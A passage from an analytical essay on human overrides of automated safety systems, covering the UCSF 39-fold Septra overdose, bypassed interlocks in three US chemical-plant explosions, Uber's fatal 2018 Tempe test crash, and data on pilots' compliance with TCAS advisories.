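Many of the overrides were probably reasonable. Nurses routinely raise a dose step by step until it works, and the large change that triggers a warning is then intentional. Souza and colleagues had no information about individual patients or drugs, so they could not judge which overrides were appropriate.

### The 39-fold overdose at UCSF

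In July 2013 a 16-year-old boy with NEMO syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He was supposed to take one tablet of the antibiotic Septra that evening, but a nurse gave him 38½. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, later interviewed the staff and reconstructed the error in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

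The resident, a doctor in training, had ordered the drug by body weight, and the calculated dose did not match the size of a tablet. The pharmacist asked her to re-enter it as 160 milligrams, which is one tablet. She typed 160, but the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the computer multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, which was between 38 and 39 kilograms. The 60-fold pump error was the same kind of mix-up.

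The resident clicked past an overdose alert. She had become used to alerts that did not matter. *The Doctor*, the chapter about her in Wachter's book, calls them "a constant nuisance" and says that even ordering Tylenol every four hours for a child with a fever triggered one.

The order then went back to the pharmacist. The following chapter, *The Pharmacist*, explains that the hospital did not let any order go straight from doctor to nurse, and that he had to approve every drug order for the children's wards. He received an alert too, and he also overrode it. The two checks were less independent than they looked, because both people saw many needless alerts and had reason to believe they had just sorted out this dose together.

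Both alerts were correct in the sense used here. If either the resident or the pharmacist had fixed the order, the boy would have received one tablet.

According to Wachter's account, quoted in Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, a robot collected the tablets, placed them on half a dozen rings and sent them to the ward. No one in the pharmacy counted them out. The pharmacist told Wachter that technicians only sorted the robot's packages by location and put them in a bin. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) argues that a pharmacist counting pills by hand twenty years earlier would probably have questioned the order. That seems likely, since the number of tablets was much more unusual than the number on the screen.

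The nurse did find the dose strange, but she was filling in on an unfamiliar ward and the nurse in charge was busy, so she relied on the barcode scanner. It confirmed that 38½ tablets was the right amount, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016). The scanner only compared the tablets with the order, so it could catch a wrong drug or a missing tablet but not a mistake in the order itself.

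The nurse who gave the pills followed the computer's instructions, unlike a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who overrode a drug cabinet in 2017 and gave a patient a fatal wrong drug. The resident and the pharmacist had already dismissed a correct warning. She rightly doubted the dose, but gave it because a machine had confirmed it. When Wachter asked what she had been thinking, she said she had thought "what a good kid he is" for taking all the pills, and began to cry.

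Just after midnight the boy complained of numbness and tingling all over his body. According to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015), the tingling was worse two hours later. He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

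## Interlocks bypassed to keep production going

An interlock stops a worker from continuing unless he bypasses it. Chemical plants often provide a way to do this, such as a spare air hose or a password, because repairs and emergencies sometimes require it. Workers may then use the bypass during normal operation, when the interlock is delaying their work. Three explosions at American plants between 2004 and 2008 happened after workers bypassed interlocks in this way.

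### The wrong reactor at Formosa Plastics

On 23 April 2004, an explosion at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and severely injured three. The factory made PVC by heating vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, under pressure in large reactors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) concluded that an operator had drained a reactor in the middle of a batch, probably because he mistook it for one he was cleaning.

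After each batch, one operator cleared the empty reactor of dangerous gas. Another, the "blaster operator", opened a hatch at the top and washed the walls with a pressure washer. He then went to the lower level and opened the bottom valve and the drain valve to let the dirty water out. Opening the bottom valve of a running reactor would release vinyl chloride into the building, so an interlock kept the valve shut when the pressure in the reactor was above 10 psi.

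The bypass was meant for emergencies. If the pressure in a reactor rose too far, operators could connect the reactor to an empty one to avoid a reportable release into the atmosphere. This required opening the bottom valve, which the interlock kept closed at those pressures. Borden Chemical, which owned the factory until 2002, had therefore put quick-connect fittings on the air hoses that worked the valve. An operator could disconnect the valve from its controller and open it with an emergency air hose. A supervisor had to give permission but did not have to be present.

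At about 10:30 that night, the blaster operator was cleaning reactor D306. The reactors stood in groups of four, and D310, which was running, was in the same position in its group as D306 was in its own. Investigators think he went downstairs, walked to D310 by mistake and tried to open the bottom valve. It stayed shut because the pressure inside the reactor was about 70 psi. He probably decided that the valve was broken, and attached the emergency hose to drain what he thought was dirty water.

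The operator died in the explosion, so investigators inferred his reasoning from the equipment. They found reactor D306 with its hatch open and the pressure washer still inside. Reactor D310 was empty, with its valve switches set to "open" and the emergency hose connected. This is strong evidence that he bypassed the interlock. It is indirect evidence of what he believed, but he is unlikely to have knowingly drained a running reactor onto the floor.

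The reactors and their control panels were numbered, but nothing on the lower level showed whether a reactor was running. Operators did not normally carry radios, so the operator would have had to climb the stairs to ask why the valve would not open. When Borden owned the factory, each area had a group leader who knew when a bypass was appropriate. Formosa abolished these posts when it bought the factory, leaving one shift supervisor for the whole plant.

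The supervisor said the operator had neither asked permission nor told anyone about the bypass. The other workers probably took the release for a malfunction. Some stayed to relieve the pressure in the reactor instead of evacuating, and the vapour ignited within five minutes.

The interlock was correct to keep the valve shut. If the operator had not bypassed it, the vinyl chloride would have stayed in the reactor.

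Both owners had also had warnings. Operators had drained the wrong reactor at a Japanese plant in 1961, killing four people, and at a New Jersey plant in 1966, killing one. In 1992 Borden's hazard analysis recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that the emergency hose system require a supervisor's key, but Borden carried out neither recommendation. A second analysis in 1999 considered an earlier incident in which someone had emptied a running reactor by mistake, but accepted the interlock, written procedures and training as sufficient.

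In June 2003 an operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, went to the wrong reactor and released about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride, which dispersed without igniting. Managers at Illiopolis heard about it but took no action, because their reactors, unlike those at Baton Rouge, had an interlock on the bottom valve. In February 2004 an Illiopolis operator used the emergency hose without permission and emptied a running reactor into another tank, which vented vinyl chloride into the air. The company retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the explosion happened 22 days after the deadline.

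### Skipped gas washes at Sterigenics

On 19 August 2004, nearly four months after the Illiopolis explosion, a sterilization chamber exploded at a Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California. Flying glass injured four people in the control room. The plant treated medical products such as syringes with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that can burn at any concentration above 2.6 percent in air.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006) describes the normal cycle. A computer created a vacuum in the loaded chamber and injected ethylene oxide to a concentration of about 40 percent. After the treatment, it pumped about 60 percent of the gas out to a scrubber. It then ran a series of *gas washes*, each time letting in nitrogen or air and pumping the chamber out again. An operator was supposed to open the door about six inches only after these washes, which automatically opened a vent at the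 back of the chamber. The vent led to an *oxidizer*, a pollution control device that destroyed the last traces of gas and had an open flame inside.

On the morning of the accident, two technicians were looking for a fault in the gas injection. They ran a final test with 125 pounds of ethylene oxide and no products in the chamber. The test went well, and they were eager to return the chamber to production, so they asked the maintenance supervisor if they could skip the washes. They thought the washes only removed gas that had soaked into the products. The supervisor agreed and gave a technician the password.

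Investigators estimated that 50 pounds of gas remained, which is consistent with the first evacuation removing 60 percent of the 125 pounds. When the technician opened the door, the gas flowed towards the oxidizer. Nearby gas alarms sounded, but too late for anyone to shut the oxidizer down. The flame travelled back along the duct and the chamber exploded, throwing one of its doors about 75 feet. Three to seven people normally worked in that area, but none were there at the time.

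The interlocks on the door relied on an inflated gasket and pressure sensors, and the password overrode both. The computer also used only pressure to estimate how much gas the chamber held. A pressure reading can't distinguish ethylene oxide from harmless nitrogen, so no instrument in the chamber could have shown the technicians their mistake. The plant diluted the vented gas with four times as much air, but investigators estimated the concentration in the chamber at about 18 percent, so the diluted gas would still have been about 3.6 percent ethylene oxide, which is enough to burn.

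The automatic sequence was correct because the washes would have removed the explosive gas. It ran them every time, whether the chamber was full or empty, so it did not have to detect the danger.

The technicians' mistake was common at the plant. Investigators interviewed ten employees, and only managers and senior engineers knew that an empty chamber also needed washing. A training session in 1997 had covered the 60 percent figure without mentioning empty chambers, and the supervisor joined the company after that. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report in 2004 Explosion at Sterigenics International Facility* (2006) criticised the company for giving the supervisor authority over safety systems without making sure that he understood the hazard. Unlike the operator at Illiopolis, the technicians asked first, but the supervisor they had to ask made the same mistake.

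A similar explosion had already happened in 1997 at a plant in Vernon, near Los Angeles, when an operator confused two chambers and opened one in the middle of its cycle. Griffith Micro Science then owned both the Vernon and Ontario plants. Its investigators recommended gas monitoring and better interlocks throughout the company, but officials believed that the same accident could not happen at Ontario, because the computer controlled the cycle and the doors could not open partway through. A 1993 hazard analysis at Ontario had considered a door opening with gas inside, but listed the consequence as "no effect" because the automatic controls would prevent harm. Both judgements depended on nobody overriding the automation.

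NIOSH, the American institute for workplace safety research, had given the whole industry similar advice. Its alert *Preventing Worker Injuries and Deaths from Explosions* (2000) told workers to make sure all interlocks were in place before sterilization began. NIOSH also recommended monitoring the gas in the chambers, which the Ontario plant did not do.

### A cold start at Bayer CropScience

On 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel burst at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. Officials advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors. Debris struck a steel blanket around a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, but did not damage the tank.

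The vessel was meant to destroy leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down. At the normal temperature of about 135°C, it broke down soon after entering the vessel, so little was present at any time. In a cooler vessel, it could accumulate and then react all at once, producing heat and gas faster than the equipment could remove them.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), one interlock kept the feed valve shut until the vessel's contents reached a minimum temperature. Two others checked that the pressure was not too high and that the liquid was circulating. The control room operators were not supposed to have the password needed to bypass the temperature and pressure interlocks.

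The plant was restarting after Bayer had replaced the vessel and the computer control system. Workers should first have filled the vessel to about 30 percent with clean solvent and heated it. Instead they bypassed the safety devices and fed methomyl into an unheated vessel without the solvent. The staff later acknowledged skipping the solvent run but could not say who had decided to go ahead.

The operators did not know how much methomyl they were adding. Equipment faults earlier in the process had kept much of it from crystallizing, so it stayed dissolved in the waste liquid that went to the vessel. Bayer's hazard analysis called for regular samples of this liquid, but the operating procedure did not require them, and operators had no way to take one from the pipework. The procedure did state that heating the vessel with more than 1.3 percent methomyl in it could cause a runaway reaction.

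At about 10:25 p.m. control room staff sent two workers to find out why the pressure in the vessel was rising. The vent pipe had often clogged on earlier runs, and workers had routinely flushed it with steam when the pressure climbed, so the crew had a familiar explanation for the rise. The vessel exploded about ten minutes later, as the two men approached it.

Managers had set no deadline for the restart, but stocks of methomyl were running low and demand had risen for Larvin, the pesticide made from it. Staff told investigators that they looked forward to getting back to normal. According to Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast*, the investigators concluded that Bayer restarted the unit too early, under pressure to resume production.

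*CSB*, an EHS Today article on the same findings, describes the deliberate overriding of the interlock as a principal cause. The temperature interlock counts as correct because it would have kept the methomyl out of the cold vessel that night. The case is somewhat weaker than the Illiopolis case, because the liquid would still have contained too much methomyl even if the crew had heated the solvent before opening the valve. Engineers had designed the vessel's relief system for a concentration of no more than 1 percent. Hot solvent would probably have made the reaction less violent by breaking down the methomyl as it arrived, but it might not have prevented an accident.

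### How bypassing becomes routine

A bypass saves time immediately, and usually nothing bad happens. Suppose one bypass in 500 coincides with a real hazard. A worker who bypasses an interlock once a week then has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a year without an accident, and can reasonably feel that his experience shows the practice is safe. If twenty workers do the same, the chance of at least one accident among them that year is about 88 percent, so most workers' own experience understates the risk to the plant.

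An interlock that correctly blocks an action can also look like a fault, because in both cases the worker turns a switch and nothing happens. Where valves often stick, a worker who assumes the valve is stuck again will usually be right, and forcing it will usually be harmless.

Some departures from procedure improve the work. At Bayer, automatic control of the vessel's liquid level made the flow so slow that the outgoing pipe kept clogging. Operators solved the problem by switching to manual control and emptying the vessel in larger batches, but nobody updated the written procedure. Staff who know that one part of a procedure is out of date have less reason to be alarmed when a colleague departs from another part.

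Plants make safety systems easier to bypass by keeping the means close at hand. At Illiopolis, wooden blocks for disabling the fire-protection water sprays during maintenance hung from the valves. A toggle switch turned off the gas detectors, and only its position showed that they were off. Anyone could use the emergency air hose to bypass the interlock undetected, so managers could not know how often people did. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that, under a method engineers use to assess protections, the interlock would probably not have counted as an independent safeguard because it was so easy to bypass without leaving a trace.

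Workers also bypass interlocks outside chemical plants. In a survey from around 2006, Germany's accident insurers estimated that roughly a third of protective devices on machines had been tampered with, a share that is hard to blame on a few reckless workers.

After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's other PVC plants began requiring a manager's written permit for each bypass and a review every 24 hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought a policy like this, together with physical control of the air hoses, would probably have prevented the explosion.

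Physical controls could also fail. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, the bottom valve of every reactor had two locks, and the cleaning operator and the control room operator each held one of the keys. But the control room operator had to stay at his post, so he gave his key to the cleaning operator. In May 2005 a cleaning operator took both keys to the wrong reactor, unlocked the valve and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

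## Uber in Tempe: factory braking switched off and a human left as backup

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Hers was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Engineers had decided long before the trip to turn off the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, whereas workers at the chemical plants bypassed protections on the day of the explosion.

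Three protections could have prevented the crash. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking. Uber's driving software could also brake for hazards, within limits its engineers had set. The last was Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Early press accounts confused Volvo's braking system with Uber's own. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), which drew on the investigators' preliminary report, said that Uber had disabled Volvo's braking to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". The final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a similar reason for the limits on Uber's own braking but a different reason for switching off Volvo's.

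### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software tracked objects with radar, cameras and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a goal that the software assigned to its class. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

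Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. The one position left was not enough to determine which way she was walking, so the software usually treated her as stationary.

The table shows what the software recorded as she crossed from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
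| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
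| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognized, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The car was already slowing before the emergency, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because she was away from a crosswalk. It had to track such pedestrians continuously to predict that they would cross. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to deal with them, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely.

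### Why the software did not brake

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required either of two things:

- braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g (71 percent of the acceleration due to gravity)
- changing the braking force faster than 5 metres per second cubed, a quantity that engineers call *jerk*

When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert them that it had started. Uber told the NTSB that it added the suppression because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

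If the danger remained after a second, the software calculated whether it could still avoid the collision within the two limits. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

In Tempe that last rule mattered more than the one-second delay. By the time the software recognized the emergency, it could not avoid the collision within its limits. Removing only the delay would have given Vasquez an alert and a gentle slowdown one second earlier, but no hard braking.

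The recorded speeds imply that the car was then about 73 feet from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Brakes take a moment to do that, so the car might still have hit her, but at a low speed. At Uber's limit of 0.71 g, it would have needed about 87 feet to stop.

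The limit on jerk was even more restrictive. At 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, longer than the time remaining. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 30 to 35 mph if the software had immediately started braking as hard as both limits allowed.

The software had correctly recognized the emergency, though late, and hard braking would have reduced the harm.

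### Why Volvo's braking was off

Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking worked normally when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's software took control. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Volvo had given Uber access to its systems to make this possible.

Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible for two reasons. Uber had added radars that used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also could not prioritize one command over the other if both systems ordered it to brake.

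Uber switched off Volvo's system because of real engineering problems, but its own software did not fully replace it. Unlike Volvo's system, Uber's would not brake hard when it could not avoid a collision. The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without replacing all its capabilities had removed a layer of protection and made testing on public roads riskier.

### What Volvo's braking would have done

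After the crash, Volvo simulated how its standard system would have responded. Its engineers varied Herzberg's walking speed and the angle of her path to produce 20 versions of the event, and assumed that the driver did nothing. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

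Volvo, the system's manufacturer, ran this test and assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The result may therefore be too favourable.

Volvo's system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the system would have started to brake. The NTSB also says the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. A reduction of 28 mph from about 44 mph would leave an impact speed of about 16 mph, which is hard to reconcile with the simulated impacts below 10 mph but is still much slower than the actual 39 mph.

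Independent tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult crossing the road at speeds up to 37 mph. In Claims Journal (2018), David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American insurers' group, said it was possible that "the fatality may not have occurred" if the system had been able to intervene.

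On this evidence, Volvo's system was probably correct in the sense used here. The evidence that it would have slowed the car before impact is stronger than the evidence that it would have prevented the collision. But the tests used an ordinary Volvo, while Uber's car had extra radars that might have interfered with the system if it had been left on. Tempe is therefore a weaker example than Three Mile Island, where the emergency pumps were already running properly when the operators cut them back.

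### The operator as backup

Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after hitting Herzberg.

The NTSB analysed video of the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving on public roads and found that the operator spent 34 percent of that time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

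An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. Herzberg becomes visible in the dashcam footage only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night found it much brighter than it looked in the video. A police officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

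The investigators described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it rarely fails. Complacency leads people to stop checking a system that may be wrong, unlike false alarms, which can lead them to ignore correct warnings. People are worse at detecting rare failures, so making an automated system more reliable can make its human backup less effective.

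Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. If the software failed this badly once in 50,000 trips, an operator who made 73 trips would have about a 1 in 700 chance of seeing such a failure, and could easily conclude that the car did not need watching.

Complacency only partly explains why Vasquez was streaming television. Uber banned operators from using phones, and the NTSB called her longest look down a clear example of deliberate distraction. But Uber had reason to expect such behaviour. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It caught them by checking footage from in-car cameras, but it did this infrequently and usually after someone had reported a possible violation, so the true number of offenders was probably higher. Investigators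 found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any footage of Vasquez before the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. That operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague in the car who could spot a hazard or object to phone use.

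### A decision made before the trip

Unlike the Tupolev crew at Überlingen, Vasquez had no warning to follow or ignore until 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's system was off, and Uber's software did not alert her when it recognized the emergency or when it suppressed the brakes.

An engineer who restricts a protection in advance sets a rule for every later emergency, whether it is real or a false alarm. Uber's rule, for example, would have worked the same way if the object in the road had been a plastic bag. An operator who overrides a protection during an emergency decides only about that event, and may have useful information about it, such as what is visible through the windscreen.

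The NTSB accepted that such a rule, which briefly suppresses a response, might be reasonable in software under development, because engineers expect that software to make mistakes. But the rule is safe only if another protection can act in time. Uber's engineers had far longer to check this than the half-minute available at Überlingen, and the company had cameras that could show whether its operators were watching the road.

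Uber had an understandable reason for each decision. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking because of radar interference, suppressed its own because of false alarms, and removed the second operator because of the new tablet. Each decision also made the company more dependent on the remaining operator. Switching off Volvo's system broke no federal safety standard, because none required cars to have emergency braking.

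### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later. The company resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's warning and emergency braking on while its own software drove. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority. The two problems that had kept Volvo's system off could therefore be solved, although this does not show how easily Uber could have solved them before the crash.

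Uber also removed the one-second suppression and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, which would let the brakes reach 0.71 g in about a third of a second. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

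Uber reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms, but it had tested the changes only at speeds up to 25 mph. The result may not hold at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe.

The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the software would have recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. As with Volvo's simulation, this was a company's test of its own product, and engineers had updated the software after learning how the old version had failed.

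Uber put a second operator back in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

### The NTSB's findings and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg, whose blood contained methamphetamine, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did not supervise testing sufficiently.

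This statement of cause does not mention Volvo's braking or Uber's suppression by name. The NTSB covered both in separate findings, as factors that had increased the risk of testing. Someone who read only the statement of cause would not learn that the car came with a system that might have saved Herzberg.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The charge carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her conviction was an "undesignated" felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

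Vasquez's lawyers disputed what she had been looking at, Newsday reports. They said she was reading a company messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer answered that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. The different outcomes for Vasquez and Uber fit the theory that blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human.

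## How often overrides do harm and how often they help

Elaine Herzberg's death drew attention to Uber's rule of suppressing braking for one second. On earlier trips, the same rule may have prevented many needless hard stops, some of which could have caused rear-end collisions, but accident reports don't include collisions that were avoided.

A list of disasters includes harmful overrides but leaves out those that helped or made no difference. AIA/AECMA's *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (1998), a study by American and European aerospace industry associations, has a similar gap. It covers accidents and incidents in which pilots mishandled a benign engine fault, and it excludes by design pilots who had the same fault and landed safely.

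Accident lists also leave out wrong overrides that were harmless only by luck, so they understate the number of mistakes. A helpful override may look like a violation. For example, if the Boeing's crew at Überlingen had stayed level, investigators would probably have examined a near-collision in which both crews disobeyed TCAS.

### Adding up gains and losses

The net value of letting people override a system is:

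net value = (helpful overrides × average harm each avoids) − (harmful overrides × average harm each causes)

Harm here includes ordinary costs such as lost production. Overrides that make no difference add nothing to either side.

In a hypothetical example, operators override a shutdown system 10,000 times. In 9,900 cases the shutdown is unnecessary, and each override saves $2,000. In the other 100 the danger is real, and each override causes an average of $500,000 in damage. The operators are right 99 percent of the time, but they save $19.8 million and lose $50 million, so they would be $30.2 million better off never overriding the system. At this success rate, overriding saves money overall only if the average harmful override costs less than 99 times what a helpful one saves, which is $198,000 here.

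If one of the 9,900 helpful overrides also prevented a $40 million accident that the shutdown itself would have caused, the operators would come out about $9.8 million ahead. That one event in 10,000 reverses the result, and a reviewer who checked 300 of the overrides at random would have a 97 percent chance of missing it. Anyone judging a policy on overrides therefore needs to know how large the rare losses and rare rescues are, which is the hardest part to measure.

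### How often pilots follow collision orders

Researchers have better data on whether pilots comply with TCAS than on most kinds of override. An aircraft's transponder transmits each resolution advisory to radar stations on the ground, so the data include the many advisories after which no accident occurred.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,256 first orders from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, in more than nine million flight hours, about one for every 7,200 hours. They excluded the shortest orders and those with no required speed in the radar message, which left 1,032. Eight seconds after the order, 38 percent of crews were following it correctly, 24 percent were responding too weakly, 34 percent were flying in the opposite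 direction, and the rest had overdone the manoeuvre.

The international associations of pilots and air traffic controllers called the trend "alarming". Their joint notice, IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, told pilots to always follow an advisory and never manoeuvre against one, even if they decide not to follow it.

The 34 percent figure is misleading, however, because the eight-second test is too strict. The designers of TCAS allowed pilots five seconds to react and assumed they would then change vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A pilot in level flight who responds to a descend order in exactly this way takes 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute, and so just fails the test.

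Most of the orders were to level off from a climb or descent, which takes longer still. The climbing aircraft that received these orders were gaining more than 2,100 feet a minute on average. At that rate, a pilot who responded as the designers assumed would need about 9.4 seconds to level off. The aircraft would still be climbing at 8 seconds, and the test could class this as flying in the opposite direction. The share of these aircraft classed as opposite fell from 42 percent at 8 seconds to 22 percent at 12 and 14 percent at 16. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of the responses classed as opposite in this group were actually late.

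They therefore devised a second test, which allows for reaction time and counts a crew as following the order if it is changing its vertical speed fast enough, even if it has not yet reached the required speed. By this test, 55 percent followed the order, 31 percent responded too weakly, 9 percent did not respond and only 1 percent went the wrong way. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen, who began a descent as the order to climb sounded, would fail both tests.

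Crews told to level off did better on the second test, but crews told to climb or descend still did poorly. Of the 270 crews told to climb or descend, 31 percent followed the order, 39 percent responded too weakly, and 27 percent did nothing or went the wrong way. Slowness does not explain most of the inaction. Of the 42 crews that showed no response at 12 seconds, 36 had also shown none at 8.

Other researchers have reported higher compliance with climb and descend orders. Eurocontrol's *TCAS II performance in European TMAs* (2009) covers the airspace around major airports in the winter of 2007–08. Londner and Moss analysed American data from 2008 to 2016 in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (2017), which also cites an earlier American study.

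| Data | Orders counted | What counted as following | Share that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michalski and Drozdowski, strict test | 1,032, mostly to level off | Required vertical speed reached at 8 seconds | 38% |
| Same data, second test | About 1,030 | Fast enough change after a 5-second reaction | 55% |
| Same data, second test | 270 to climb or descend | Same | 31% |
| Eurocontrol, 2007–08 | 46 to climb or descend | Compliant response visible on radar | 59% |
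| Earlier American study | Climb or descend | At least 400 feet a minute in the right direction | 41% of climbs, 59% of descents |
| Londner and Moss | 80,955 to climb or descend | At least 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% |

These differences don't show that European pilots have become worse or that American pilots are better. The American tests required barely a quarter of the 1,500 feet a minute that TCAS commands, so a crew could easily pass with a weak response.

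Radar also can't show how many of these crews decided not to follow TCAS, which is what counts as an override here. A crew that climbed too gently may have meant to obey. The share of overrides among all the European orders could therefore be anywhere from about 10 percent, if every weak response was an attempt to comply, to about 41 percent, if none was. The radar updated only about every four seconds, which makes the timing imprecise, and it did not record what the pilots saw or said. Airlines hold more precise flight recordings, but researchers can seldom get them, for commercial and legal reasons.

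Some crews could not receive a TCAS order. In two weeks of European airline flights, 1.4 percent had no working TCAS, and 0.6 percent had it set to give traffic warnings but no orders. Michalski and Drozdowski think most crews in the second group had chosen that setting by mistake.

### Why few ignored orders end in a collision

Many of these orders concern aircraft that were never going to collide. TCAS projects the aircraft's current paths without accounting for what the crews intend. When an aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned altitude and another is flying 1,000 feet above that altitude, the first crew may get an order to level off when they were about to do so anyway. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51 percent of advisories in the United States came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet, and 12 percent came during approaches to parallel runways.

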